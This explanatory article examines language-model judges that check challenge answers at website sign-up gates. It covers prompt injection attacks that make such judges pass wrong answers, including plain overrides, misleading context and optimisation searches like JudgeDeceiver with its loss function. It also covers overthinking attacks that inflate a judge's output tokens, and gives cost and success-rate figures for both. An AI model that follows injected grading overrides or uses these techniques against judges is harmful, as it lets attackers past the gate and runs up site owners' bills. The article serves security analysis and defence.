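# Prompt injection and overthinking attacks on language models that check challenge answers

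## How a language model can be used to check answers on the web

Many websites set visitors a small task, called a challenge, before letting them open an account, post a comment or fetch a page. The part of the service that issues the challenge, checks the answer and grants or refuses access is called the gate. For most of their history, gates have used ordinary programs to check answers, because the right answer was a number or a few letters already on file. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also check answers written in free prose. But it has to process whatever the visitor wrote, and that text can steer it towards a pass (prompt injection) or make it generate far more text than checking the answer requires (an overthinking attack).

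### CAPTCHAs and proof of work

The best-known challenge is the CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In the classic version, described in Cloudflare's *How CAPTCHAs work*, the visitor sees distorted letters, types them into a form and has to try again if they don't match. Later versions show a grid of photographs and ask for every square with a traffic light. *COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a server-side arrangement that is much the same in both. The browser receives the images and the instruction, the server keeps the one correct answer, and the visitor learns only whether the submission passed. Both versions depend on the task being easy for people and hard for programs.

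Proof of work requires every client to carry out a computation that is slow to do but quick to verify. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in the early 1990s to deter junk mail. In a common version, the server sends a random string and asks for a number which, when joined to that string and run through a hash function (a function that turns any input into a fixed number of random-looking bits), gives an output starting with *k* zeros. The client can do no better than trial and error, which takes about 2^*k* attempts on average, while the server can check the answer with a single hash. With *k* = 20, the client computes roughly a million hashes. This delay is barely noticeable to a single visitor, but it adds up for a spammer sending ten million messages. However, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* that graphics processors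 or a botnet can reduce this burden.

CAPTCHAs often fail to block automated logins. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) set up seven login pages behind four widely used defences. They tried to get past them with seven commercial solving services, which sell CAPTCHA answers at $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand, and with eight browser agents, programs in which a language model operates a web browser. Each service made 100 attempts at every page it supported. All seven services passed Google's reCAPTCHA v2, the one with the checkbox and the photo grid, every time. Only two accepted jobs for a rival product, hCaptcha. Both always passed its easy setting, and on the hard one they passed 58 and 100 times out of 100. The services averaged only 23% against reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle and silently scores each session for signs of automation.

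The agents had mixed results on CAPTCHAs. Two hosted agents with built-in CAPTCHA solvers passed photo grids and hCaptcha puzzles. Others found the widget but failed the puzzle, and no agent solved some of the hCaptcha puzzles. Reasoning ability hardly mattered for reCAPTCHA v3. Four agents that failed it with a fresh browser each passed 18 to 20 of 20 attempts when the browser carried an established Google account, and in the few failed attempts, the agent never finished the login. An agent with a solver and an established account can therefore pass the old challenges, and an attacker can get both cheaply.

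Models without such equipment do less well, but they can try again. Wang and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 18 CAPTCHA types and found an average first-try success rate of 42.3%. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a puzzle type 42% of the time would therefore solve it within three attempts about 80% of the time.

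Silent scoring is the industry's main response, but a score for the browser doesn't measure what the visitor knows or has read. It also fits poorly with a web where many agents do tasks for real people. Some site owners would rather make agents pay a little than shut them out. Others want to admit agents but block simple scripts, which is the aim of *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026). A discussion forum may want some evidence that a newcomer has read what is being discussed. These are all reasons to use challenges made of words, and a person or program then has to judge whether the answers are right.

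### Exact match and the LM judge

A fiction readers' forum might ask each newcomer to read a one-page story and explain in a sentence why its narrator is unreliable. The owners would store a reference answer, such as "The narrator says he slept through the fire but later describes the colour of the flames."

An exact-match check would convert the reply to lower case, strip the punctuation and extra spaces, and test whether the result equals the stored answer. Almost no honest reader would pass. Someone who writes "you can't be asleep and also know the flames were green" has understood the story but shares almost no wording with the stored answer. Storing twenty accepted answers instead of one would not fix this, because the next reader would phrase it differently again. Searching for keywords is no better, since "he slept through the fire, so we can trust him" contains the keywords but is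 wrong.

Exact matching works when the owner can choose questions with one short answer, and people have long run gates this way. meyerweb's *wp gatekeeper* (2005) presented a question-and-answer gate for blog comments, built instead of an image CAPTCHA mainly for accessibility. A spammer who learns a fixed answer can keep using it, and the author planned to let blog owners replace the keys daily, weekly or monthly. Xu and Li's prototype generates a fresh question each time and compares the tidied reply with a set of accepted answers; making and checking one challenge takes about a third of a millisecond.

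Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording. In 2017 NRKbeta, the technology site of Norway's public broadcaster, began asking would-be commenters on some articles three multiple-choice questions about the text, as Nieman Lab reported. This tests reading without needing a judge, but a script can pass by guessing. If each question had four options, a script choosing at random would get all three right once in 64 tries on average, and it could easily make that many attempts.

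None of these alternatives works for the forum's question, because the owners want an explanation in the newcomer's own words. This is a reason to use an LM judge, a language model that takes the submitted answer, together with whatever it needs to assess it, and returns a verdict such as PASS or FAIL. An LM judge can accept paraphrases and handle questions that have no reference answer, such as which book changed the applicant's mind and how.

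Another, more mundane motive is to save labour. In *Strategies for filtering spam / AI user accounts?*, a thread on the support forum of the discussion software Discourse, an administrator describes a backlog that often kept new users waiting a week or two. The team considered written questionnaires but decided it did not have the capacity to read the answers. A language model is an obvious temptation for such a team because it can read each answer for a fraction of a cent.

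### One request, step by step

With an LM judge in place, a sign-up at the fiction forum runs as follows.

1. The newcomer opens the sign-up page. The gate sends the story and the question to the browser and keeps the reference answer on the server.
2. The newcomer submits a reply. **Attacker-written text enters the system here.** The page asks for one sentence about a narrator, but the sender may be a script and may submit anything that the form's length limit allows.
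3. The gate's code assembles the judge's input by joining four pieces of text: the grading rules, the question, the reference answer and the reply. **Attacker-written text enters the model's input here**, next to the owners' instructions.
4. The model processes the whole input and generates its output, perhaps with a stretch of reasoning first and the verdict at the end.
5. The gate's code looks for PASS or FAIL in that output. This part is ordinary string matching again.
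6. The gate opens the account or refuses it. If the output holds no verdict, because the model ran too long or wrote something else, the gate needs a rule for that as well. It can fail open, which means granting access, or fail closed, which means refusing it.

An exact-match check also handles text from a stranger at step 2, but its code only tests the reply for equality, so a reply containing an instruction just doesn't match. With an LM judge, the input at step 3 contains both the stranger's text and the rules for grading it.

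### Two attacks on the judge

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. It takes the input as a single sequence of tokens, generates one more, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The forum can put labels or quotation marks around the reply, but those are tokens too, and the model has only learned, more or less reliably, to treat the text between them as material to assess.

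Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction when it should treat it as data. At the forum, an attacker who has not read the story might submit text that resembles another grading rule or a note that grading is over. If the judge follows it, the judge outputs PASS, and the gate's code, which receives only that word, opens the account. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the verdict or effect they wanted. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong or empty answers that a judge passes, and it can be well above zero even without injected instructions if the judge grades badly.

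The second attack goes after the length of the output. Reasoning models generate reasoning tokens while working towards an answer; providers often hide these from view but charge for them. Wang and colleagues, pricing the CAPTCHA solver's side of the contest, compute the cost of one model call as

cost = (input tokens ÷ 1,000) × input price + (output tokens ÷ 1,000) × output price,

with both prices quoted per thousand tokens. The same sum gives the forum's bill for one verdict. Its owners control the first term, since they wrote the rules and can limit the length of the reply. The second depends on how long the model goes on, and the reply influences that. An overthinking attack is input designed to make a reasoning model generate many more tokens than the task needs, for instance by slipping in a decoy problem, a harmless-looking puzzle that the model sets about solving before it returns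 to the narrator. The ratio of tokens under attack to tokens on normal input is the amplification. To take invented figures, a judge that normally spends 200 output tokens on a reply and spends 10,000 on a doctored one shows an amplification of 50, and the attacker has paid for one short paragraph.

One attack aims for a false pass, which makes the gate admit someone it should reject. A single false pass may be enough, since the account stays open until somebody notices it. Retries help the attacker, as they do with CAPTCHAs. An injection that works 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The other attack aims to make the judge do excess computation, so the sender doesn't need to pass and may not want to. The attack succeeds if it raises the forum's bill or makes honest newcomers wait behind replies that each occupy the judge for minutes.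 This reverses proof of work, because the server does the heavy computation and the client controls how much it has to do.

The aims of the two attacks overlap at step 6. The natural defence against runaway reasoning is a token cap, a fixed limit on how many tokens the judge may generate for one answer. A judge that hits the cap has usually not reached a verdict. If the forum then accepts the answer (fails open), perhaps so that an outage doesn't block real users, an overthinking attack also lets the attacker in. If it rejects the answer (fails closed), the budget is safer, but an honest reader with a long-winded reply may be locked out. Kumar and colleagues give both attacks as reasons not to use LM judges in gates of this kind.

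### LM judges in gates today

The few documented cases of an LM judge deciding who gets in are small. The clearest is AI Joingate, a bot for Discord, the chat platform on which communities run their own servers. Its directory entry, Top.gg's *AI Joingate*, describes a bot that asks each new member a series of questions, judges from the answers whether the person is ready to join, and assigns the role that opens the server's channels. The fiction forum's design is nearly the same. The entry has one review, from a user who called it the first AI onboarding bot they had seen, and a second directory entry, Discord Bot List's *AI Joingate Discord Bot*, lists the number of servers and users as unknown. Both entries advertise that the bot handles irrelevant input, but neither mentions hostile input.

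Telegram may matter more because of its size. According to Qualtir, the messaging service now offers "Guardian" bots, which it presents as AI administrators. They can collect free-text answers from people asking to join a group, then approve or decline the request or pass a recommendation to a human. In the example given, a music producers' group asks what BPM means. Qualtir does not say how a bot grades the reply, and a short list of accepted strings would be enough to check for "beats per minute".

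In other cases a person still makes the decision, or the model does a related job. incodescripts' *AI Whitelist Application System* is a Discord bot sold to owners of role-playing game servers. It scores written applications and lists their strengths and red flags, but it never rejects anyone automatically, and staff make the decision. Umputun's *How I Fought Telegram Spam and What Came of It* (2024) describes a bot that can use an OpenAI model to judge whether a message is spam, which exposes the model to strangers' text in much the same way but without a challenge. In *Learner Mode?*, another Discourse thread, a participant suggests making newcomers talk to a language model before they may post, and using the session to spot spammers.

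The known gates built for AI agents set tasks that don't need an LM judge. In *ACAPTCHA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed five open-source examples, with tasks such as computing a hash or listing prime numbers, and objected that a ten-line script could solve any of them. Browser Use, a company that makes browser agents, ran a sign-up gate that posed a garbled word problem about two trains and a bird, with a number for an answer (Secilmis, *Prove You Are a Robot*). The company retired the gate in August 2026.

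Ousat and colleagues searched 350,174 landing pages of popular sites for the four defences they had tested and found at least one on 35,786. Two-thirds of those pages used reCAPTCHA v3, which gives visitors no challenge, and none of the four products requires a written explanation. The crawl looked only for those vendors' scripts, so it would have missed sign-up forms that forum owners had connected to commercial models, and there may be many of these. On the public record, the risk to web gates still lies mostly in the future, and most of the evidence on how LM judges behave under attack comes from judges used for other tasks.

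## What design and cost arguments show

The clearest advice against LM judges in gates comes from the September 2025 design paper by Kumar and colleagues. They wanted a gate that slows web agents down by making them spend tokens on a puzzle. The attacker they had in mind controls one or more agents, knows the gate's general design, and wants either to overload a site or to scrape its content in bulk. Against that attacker, they argue, a gate needs nine properties:

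- A1: The server can generate challenges quickly and cheaply.
- A2: The server can check any answer in constant time, with no noticeable delay.
- A3: Solving a challenge costs the agent real effort.
- S1: There are billions of different challenges, so memorising or reusing answers doesn't help.
- S2: Storing, choosing and serving challenges stays cheap under heavy traffic.
- R1: No cheap shortcut works, such as a web search, an off-the-shelf solver or low-paid human labour.
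- R2: Checking answers gives attackers no new way to harm the server.
- C1: The owner can adjust the difficulty.
- C2: Agents that handle only text, or that run on small models, can still take part.

Under R2, the paper gives two examples of what to avoid. One is running code that strangers submit, which can expose flaws in the server's software. The other is using a language model to judge answers, which the paper claims risks prompt injection and overthinking attacks. It makes this claim in half a sentence and does not test it. None of its experiments has a language model grade a stranger's answer, since its gate compares the submitted word with a stored solution. For overthinking, it cites an earlier paper on slowdown attacks that all five authors co-wrote, and for prompt injection it cites nothing.

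A2 and R2 matter a good deal in Kumar and colleagues' comparison of challenge types. Coding problems fail both because the server has to run each submitted program in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), which is slow, and the sandbox may have security holes. The table also marks coding problems as cheap to solve, although the text calls them expensive. Advanced science and mathematics problems fail A2 because checking an answer often takes a detailed grading rubric, and they fail R2 because such complicated checking may allow new attacks. The paper doesn't say who would apply the rubric, but a gate that must answer within seconds would probably use a language model. CAPTCHAs and proof of work pass both tests but lose marks for shortcuts and for excluding some agents. Kumar and colleagues' own word puzzle is the only type that passes all nine tests, so the table is partly an argument for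 their design.

Not all nine properties apply to every gate. The fiction forum's gate is meant to check whether a newcomer has read a story, and it doesn't particularly need to make answering expensive, so A3 hardly matters there. A2 and R2 still apply because they concern what happens to the server. Kumar and colleagues also treat the properties as matters of degree, so a small site can accept some risk.

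### The client should pay first

The idea behind A2 is much older than language models. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that a sender should have to compute a "pricing function" before a message is delivered. The function must be moderately hard to compute, its result must be easy to check, and computing it for a thousand messages must take about a thousand times as much work as for one. As an example, they suggested ten seconds of processor time for the sender and a hundredth of a second for the recipient.

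Their simplest function is taking a square root modulo a large prime *p*. Given *x*, the sender must find a *y* such that *y*² and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. For a 1,024-bit prime, the known methods take at least about a thousand multiplications. The recipient's mail program squares *y* once, compares the remainders, and discards the message if they differ.

*Client Puzzles* (Juels and Brainard, 1999) applied the same idea to servers under attack, using a restaurant as an analogy. A saboteur can close a restaurant for the evening by phoning in false bookings for every table. Suppose instead that each booking requires solving a puzzle that takes an hour, the restaurant has 40 tables, and nobody can book more than a day ahead. An honest diner can manage one puzzle, but a lone saboteur working round the clock can solve only 24, which leaves 16 tables free.

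The puzzle protocol was designed to counter SYN flooding, in which a client opens thousands of network connections and never completes them, while the server reserves memory for each one. The server instead answers each request with a puzzle and reserves nothing until it receives a correct solution. It doesn't have to store the puzzle, because it derives each one from a secret key, the time and the request. The client returns the time and the request with its solution, so the server can recompute the puzzle.

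*New Client Puzzle Outsourcing Techniques for DoS Resistance* (Waters, Juels and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that even this small amount of checking is a weakness, because an attacker could flood a server with bogus solutions that it must hash before rejecting. In the paper's experiment, checking puzzles in the existing way raised the processing time for each new connection request by about 80%. The proposed remedy was for the server to compute the valid solutions in advance and look up each submission in a table. This requires puzzles with one or very few correct solutions, whereas the forum's question about an unreliable narrator has many.

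If a single hash per submission was worth removing, calling a language model for each one looks like a serious step in the wrong direction. An LM judge does its heavy computation before the gate has checked whether the client has done any. An owner could require each sender to solve a client puzzle before the judge runs. This would help against floods, but Waters and colleagues note that the burden falls mainly on honest visitors, because a person has to wait while the puzzle runs, whereas an attacker can leave the waiting to machines.

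### What one submission costs the gate

The owner's bill for one verdict follows the formula that Wang and colleagues used for a CAPTCHA solver:

cost per submission = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Suppose the grading rules, question, reference answer and reply come to 500 tokens at $2 per million, and the judge generates 300 tokens at $10 per million. The input costs $0.001 and the output $0.003, so the verdict costs $0.004. If a decoy problem in the reply makes the judge generate thirteen times as many tokens, or 3,900, the output costs $0.039 and the verdict $0.040. A million such submissions would cost the owner $40,000, compared with $4,000 for ordinary ones.

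In this example, the output grows thirteenfold but the bill grows only tenfold, because the attack does not change the input charge. The thirteenfold increase is an invented figure, and only experiments can show how much a reply can lengthen a judge's output. A token cap would limit the output charge but leave some verdicts unfinished.

If each submission costs the attacker $0.00001, a million cost $10, and the owner loses $4,000 for every dollar the attacker spends. If some other obstacle raises the price of an attempt to $0.001, the ratio falls to 40 to 1, which still favors the attacker. By comparison, a million challenges at the prototype gate that Xu and Li built, at a third of a millisecond each, would use less than six minutes of processor time.

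When owners run a model on their own hardware, the attack uses up capacity instead of adding to a bill. If the judge generates 100 tokens a second, a normal verdict takes 3 seconds and a stretched one takes 39. At ten submissions a second, the server would have about 30 verdicts in progress in normal use and 390 under attack. Kumar and colleagues counted tokens and left out prices, arguing that prices partly reflect providers' commercial strategy. The dollar figures here will go out of date, but the tenfold growth of the bill depends only on the token counts and on how much more output costs than input.

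None of this depends on the answer being right. The LM judge processes the answer and generates reasoning before it gives a verdict, so a wrong answer costs the owner as much as a correct one, and sometimes more. Kumar and colleagues defend their puzzles by arguing that an adversary gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose, because a wrong answer simply leads to a refusal. That holds for their design, where a refusal requires only one comparison of two strings. It doesn't hold for an LM judge, because an attacker who wants to run up the owner's bill doesn't need access and can do it by submitting many answers that are refused.

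### When injection is cheaper than an honest answer

An attacker who does want access can also answer the question properly, perhaps with a language model. Injection is attractive only if it costs less for each successful entry. Call the cost of one attempt *c*, the chance that an attempt succeeds *p*, and the cost of one honest solution *s*. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/*p* of them on average for each success, at a cost of *c*/*p*. Injection is cheaper when *c*/*p* is less than *s*, which is the same as

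*p* > *c* / *s*

With $0.001 per attempt and $0.05 per honest solution, the break-even point is 2%. If an attempt costs $0.00001, the break-even point falls to 0.02%, or one success in 5,000. The $0.05 is plausible for a hard puzzle because reasoning models spent about 4,400 output tokens on each of Kumar and colleagues' puzzles, or $0.044 at the output price used above. The formula assumes that an honest solution always passes. If the solver is right only half the time, it pays for two solutions per entry on average, and the break-even point halves.

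The result is different for easier questions. A model could read the forum's one-page story and explain what is wrong with the narrator for perhaps $0.004, about what the judge's call costs. The table gives the success rate that an injection would need to exceed in each case.

| Cost of one attempt | Honest answer costs $0.05 | Honest answer costs $0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.00001 | 0.02% | 0.25% |
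| $0.0001 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| $0.001 | 2% | 25% |
| $0.005 | 10% | Injection never pays |

The two right-hand columns suggest that injection threatens expensive challenges most. An attacker facing the forum's question, at a tenth of a cent per try, would do better to answer it unless the injection worked more than a quarter of the time. But a gate meant to slow agents down needs a high *s*, which makes injection worthwhile even at very low success rates. The owner can influence which row applies. At the prices that Ousat and colleagues found for commercial solving services, putting a CAPTCHA in front of the judge would add between $0.0001 and $0.005 to the cost of each attempt, so even a CAPTCHA that stops nobody may have some value.

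Such small rates matter because attackers can try repeatedly. A 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts. Real attempts may not be independent, though. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Attackers trying to hijack the model while it worked as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Some tasks were probably easy to hijack and others nearly impossible, so later attempts mostly went to the hard ones. These results are for agents, not judges, but the same pattern in judges would mean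 that the simple formula overstates how much repeated attempts help against a well-defended judge.

Reuse can push the error the other way. Suppose the 1% figure arises because one injected text in a hundred works nearly every time and the rest never work. The attacker needs about a hundred tries to find a good one, and after that almost every submission gets through. The cost of the search is then spread over all the later entries. If the search costs *D* and the attacker wants *N* entries, each of which succeeds with probability *r* per attempt, injection pays when

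*D*/*N* + *c*/*r* < *s*

Suppose a search costs $100, with *c* at $0.001 and *s* at $0.05 as before. Spread over 1,000 entries, the search costs $0.10 per entry, so honest solving is cheaper. Spread over 10,000, it costs $0.01 per entry, and any text that works more than 2.5% of the time is worth using. Dwork and Naor wanted to rule out this kind of bulk discount. They thought a broken pricing function would do limited harm, because a cheat who sent only a few messages would hardly matter and one who sent many would arouse suspicion, after which the operator could change the function. A gate's owner can likewise change the question or the grading rules, but an injection that exploits the underlying model might still work after both changes.

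Reusing an injection also defeats the purpose of gates meant to admit agents and exclude scripts. Xu and Li take a correct answer as evidence that a language model took part. If they had used an LM judge, a simple script could have passed by pasting in a stored injection, with no model on the sender's side.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

All these calculations assume that *p* is above zero. The way language models handle their input gives reason to expect this, and security researchers usually explain it by comparison with SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. A carelessly written shopping site might build a command by joining its own text to whatever a customer typed in the search box. A customer who types the punctuation that ends a search term, followed by a command, can then get the database to run that command.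 Parameterised queries prevent this. The site first sends a command with an empty slot, and the database settles the command's structure before the customer's text goes into the slot. The database then treats the text as a value to search for, whatever it contains.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. A database treats commands and values as different kinds of thing, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train it to give some passages priority, or mark untrusted text with tags, and he accepts that this makes attacks harder. But these methods try to add a distinction that the technology doesn't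 contain. An earlier NCSC post had already raised the possibility that the problem was inherent. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) traces the comparison with SQL injection back to the earliest accounts of prompt injection, and David C considers it dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix.

His main example is very close to an LM judge. A recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV against the job requirements, and the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV telling the model to approve it. The gate has the same structure, with a challenge answer in place of the CV.

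David C prefers to describe such a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that somebody without them manages to use. He recommends ordinary, rule-based safeguards around the model. He also passes on a rule, from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whichever party's text it is processing. The rule is sensible for an assistant that reads e-mail, but an LM judge can hardly follow it, because the judge's job is to grant something that the writer of the text does not yet have. A judge could comply if it only made recommendations to a human moderator, but not if it granted access itself.

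Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, as the latest case of a single channel carrying both commands and data. They argue that the older problems were solved by changing the structure, never by recognising malicious input. They agree with the NCSC on the main point, though, which is that ordinary language has no grammar that would let a model separate commands from data, as SQL's grammar lets a database do. They conclude that the separation has to be enforced outside the model, by fixed rules on which actions it may take. In a small test with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, one such system cut the average success rate of injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed with the defence in mind did no better.

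This remedy doesn't work well for a judge. A rule outside the model can block an agent from sending money to a new account, whatever the model's input contains. A judge has only two actions, PASS and FAIL, and both are legitimate. Blocking only the undeserved passes would require checking whether the answer was right, which is the job the owner gave to the model. Outside rules can still reduce the damage, for instance by limiting how many accounts the gate opens in an hour or by holding a newcomer's first posts for review.

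There is also a formal version of the argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove that perfect prevention is impossible inside a standard model. Such a model first turns every token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and it uses the same conversion for the owner's rules and the stranger's reply. The word "answer" gets the same embedding in both. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

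½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 if they have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap at all. With a TV of 0.98, the best guesser is still wrong 1% of the time. The rest of the argument is that untrusted tokens feed into the same computation that produces the decision, and that a finite amount of training cannot guarantee correct behaviour over the unlimited number of ways to encode a message.

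The weak point in the argument is the overlap between the model's representations of trusted and untrusted text. Pant and colleagues prove this overlap for raw embeddings, since the two kinds of text share words, but they assume it for later representations, which also reflect a token's position and surroundings and matter more for the verdict. The assumption seems reasonable given how often attacks succeed, but much of the argument depends on it. They also exempt systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave the decision to a mechanism outside the model. The forum's gate wouldn't qualify for the second exemption, because its code just copies the model's verdict.

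Some researchers have tried to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model. In the design that *ASIDE* (2025) describes, the operator labels each piece of input as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embeddings of the data by 90 degrees. The same word then has a different embedding in a grading rule than in a reply, which removes the overlap at the first step. Qwen3-8B got its best score, 71.4%, at that angle on a test of how well it kept instructions and data apart. The boundary therefore depends partly on design, and future judges may have a firmer one, but a gate that relied on this version would have only partial separation.

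### The rates that no argument supplies

An impossibility proof of this kind rules out only a success rate of exactly zero. The judge could still fail on one injection in two or one in a billion, and these pose very different risks to its owner. The break-even formula gives the *p* at which an attack becomes worthwhile, but the actual *p* and the amplification still have to be measured.

Published scores for other uses of language models are a poor substitute for testing the checker itself. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), human attackers and adaptive methods routinely defeat models with near-perfect reported results on standard injection tests, with success rates approaching 100%. The gap arises because a standard test uses a fixed list of attacks, while a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. A gate that returns PASS or FAIL to anyone who submits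 an answer gives attackers that kind of feedback.

Showing that a rate is low also takes many attempts. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a judge stays under the 2% threshold would therefore take about 150 attempts with no successes. The 0.02% threshold would take about 15,000, and the result would cover only the kinds of injection the testers had tried.

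## Experiments with injected instructions against LM judges

Nearly all the measured success rates for injections against LM judges come from chatbot evaluation rather than from guarding a website. Chatbot developers have to compare thousands of answers, and many now use a language model to do this, a practice they call "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge either picks the better of two answers (pairwise comparison) or scores a single answer, often out of ten (absolute scoring). A developer might cheat such a judge to move a chatbot up a public ranking. Like an attacker at the fiction forum, the developer controls the submitted text but not the judge's instructions.

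### Overrides, misleading context and automated search

A plain override is a command, placed in the answer, to ignore the grading rules and return a particular verdict. The attacker needs to know little more than that a language model will process the answer, though it helps to know the verdict format, such as numbers, letters or words like PASS. Some overrides first imitate the end of the grading task, so that the command seems to belong to a new task.

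Overrides can work even when the right answer is obvious. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave six models PDF files containing sums such as 1 + 2, along with a line telling the model to skip the question and give a stated answer. One multiple-choice test tried five wrong answers. With the line in ordinary black text, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave the injected answer all five times, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so three times, and OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. On a true-or-false question, Gemini 2.5 Pro also followed the line, and only o3 answered correctly. The test was small, with one reported outcome per condition, and the models were answering questions, not grading answers. Still, it suggests that models from the same period can differ widely in how readily they follow injected instructions.

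In a misleading-context attack, the attacker surrounds a wrong answer with material that makes it look correct, without giving the judge a command. This requires some idea of what the judge rewards. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) measured how persuasive language affects judges grading wrong solutions from six mathematics benchmarks. The persuasive language raised scores by up to 8% on average, and larger models resisted it little better than small ones. A rise of that size would seldom lift a plainly wrong answer above a pass mark, but it could change the result in a borderline case.

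In automated search, a program writes the injected text. It produces many variants, measures how close each one brings the judge to the desired verdict, and builds the next variants from the best. An attacker who has the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can calculate which changes look promising. Without the weights, the program has to submit variants to the judge and learn from its output, which takes many queries and some informative feedback.

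### JudgeDeceiver and search inside the model

The best-known search attack on LM judges is JudgeDeceiver, from *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, March 2024). It targets a judge that picks the best of several answers to a question. The attacker knows the question and the judge's instructions, but not the rival answers or the order in which the answers will appear. The attacker searches for a short string of tokens, δ, to attach to their own answer so that the judge chooses it even if it is bad.

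The search looks for the δ that minimises a weighted sum:

L(δ) = α·L₁(δ) + β·L₂(δ) + λ·L₃(δ)

- L₁ is −log P(verdict), where P(verdict) is the probability that the judge generates a whole sentence naming the attacker's answer as the winner.
- L₂ is −log P(letter), the same quantity for the single token that identifies the answer, such as "B".
- L₃ is the perplexity of δ, a measure of how improbable the string is according to the model. Natural-looking text has a low perplexity, so this term helps the attack get past filters that look for gibberish.

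L₁ and L₂ fall towards zero as the corresponding probability rises towards one, and α, β and λ set the balance between the terms.

The program starts with one ordinary word repeated 20 times. To pick promising replacements for each token, it uses the model's gradients, which show how the sum would respond to small changes in the input. It then tests a batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats this for up to 600 rounds. Since the attacker can't see the rival answers, Shi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write stand-ins. They also added up the results with the attacker's answer in each position, because judges tend to favour answers in certain positions.

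The JudgeDeceiver paper tests its method on 20 questions, with 50 rival answers to each, against two open models. OpenChat-3.5 chose the doctored answer 88.0% of the time on one set of questions and 89.2% on the other. Mistral-7B did so 90.8% and 93.2% of the time. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the general-purpose search method that JudgeDeceiver builds on, reached only about 30% on OpenChat and about 40% on Mistral. The paper's higher figures, 97% to 100%, come from tests on a single question.

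An answer with a hand-written sentence praising it won roughly 10% of comparisons when OpenChat was the judge and 20% when Mistral was. Even these low rates overstate the sentence's effect. In one test with Mistral, the answer won 18.8% of comparisons but won in both orders only 0.2% of the time, so nearly all its wins depended on its position. With JudgeDeceiver, the answer still won in both orders 79% to 87% of the time.

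In these experiments, Shi and colleagues attacked the same models they had used to search for the strings, so the figures do not show how well the strings transfer to other judges. In their revised version for a 2024 security conference, they add case studies on search engines, model training and the selection of software tools, and report that the detectors they tried were insufficient.

JudgeDeceiver had much lower success rates in a later comparison. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, used GCG to maximise a simpler quantity, P(B) − P(A), where B is the answer they wanted to win. This reversed the verdict in 31.2% of attempts on Qwen2.5-3B and 32.4% on Falcon3-3B, compared with 22.8% and 24.1% for JudgeDeceiver. However, they describe JudgeDeceiver as a set of universal templates that need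 no tuning for each question, whereas Shi and colleagues ran a separate search for every question. The comparison may therefore have tested something weaker than the original attack.

In the study's controls, random text of the same length changed the verdict in at most 1.5% of attempts, and successful strings with their tokens shuffled did so in at most 3.1%. Extra text alone therefore explains little of the effect. Hand-written commands and persuasive sentences worked about 5% of the time.

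### Search by querying the judge

An attacker without the model's weights can still search for attacks that work by trial and error. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) compared four attacks on five models, with 50 prompts for each of four tasks. Maloyan, who took part in that work, repeats its results and explains the methods in more detail in a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). The "rare words" attack puts a string of unusual, complex words before the injected command. The paper's "misleading context" attack combines relevant-looking material with an injected command.

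| Judge | Plain override | Rare words | Misleading context | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

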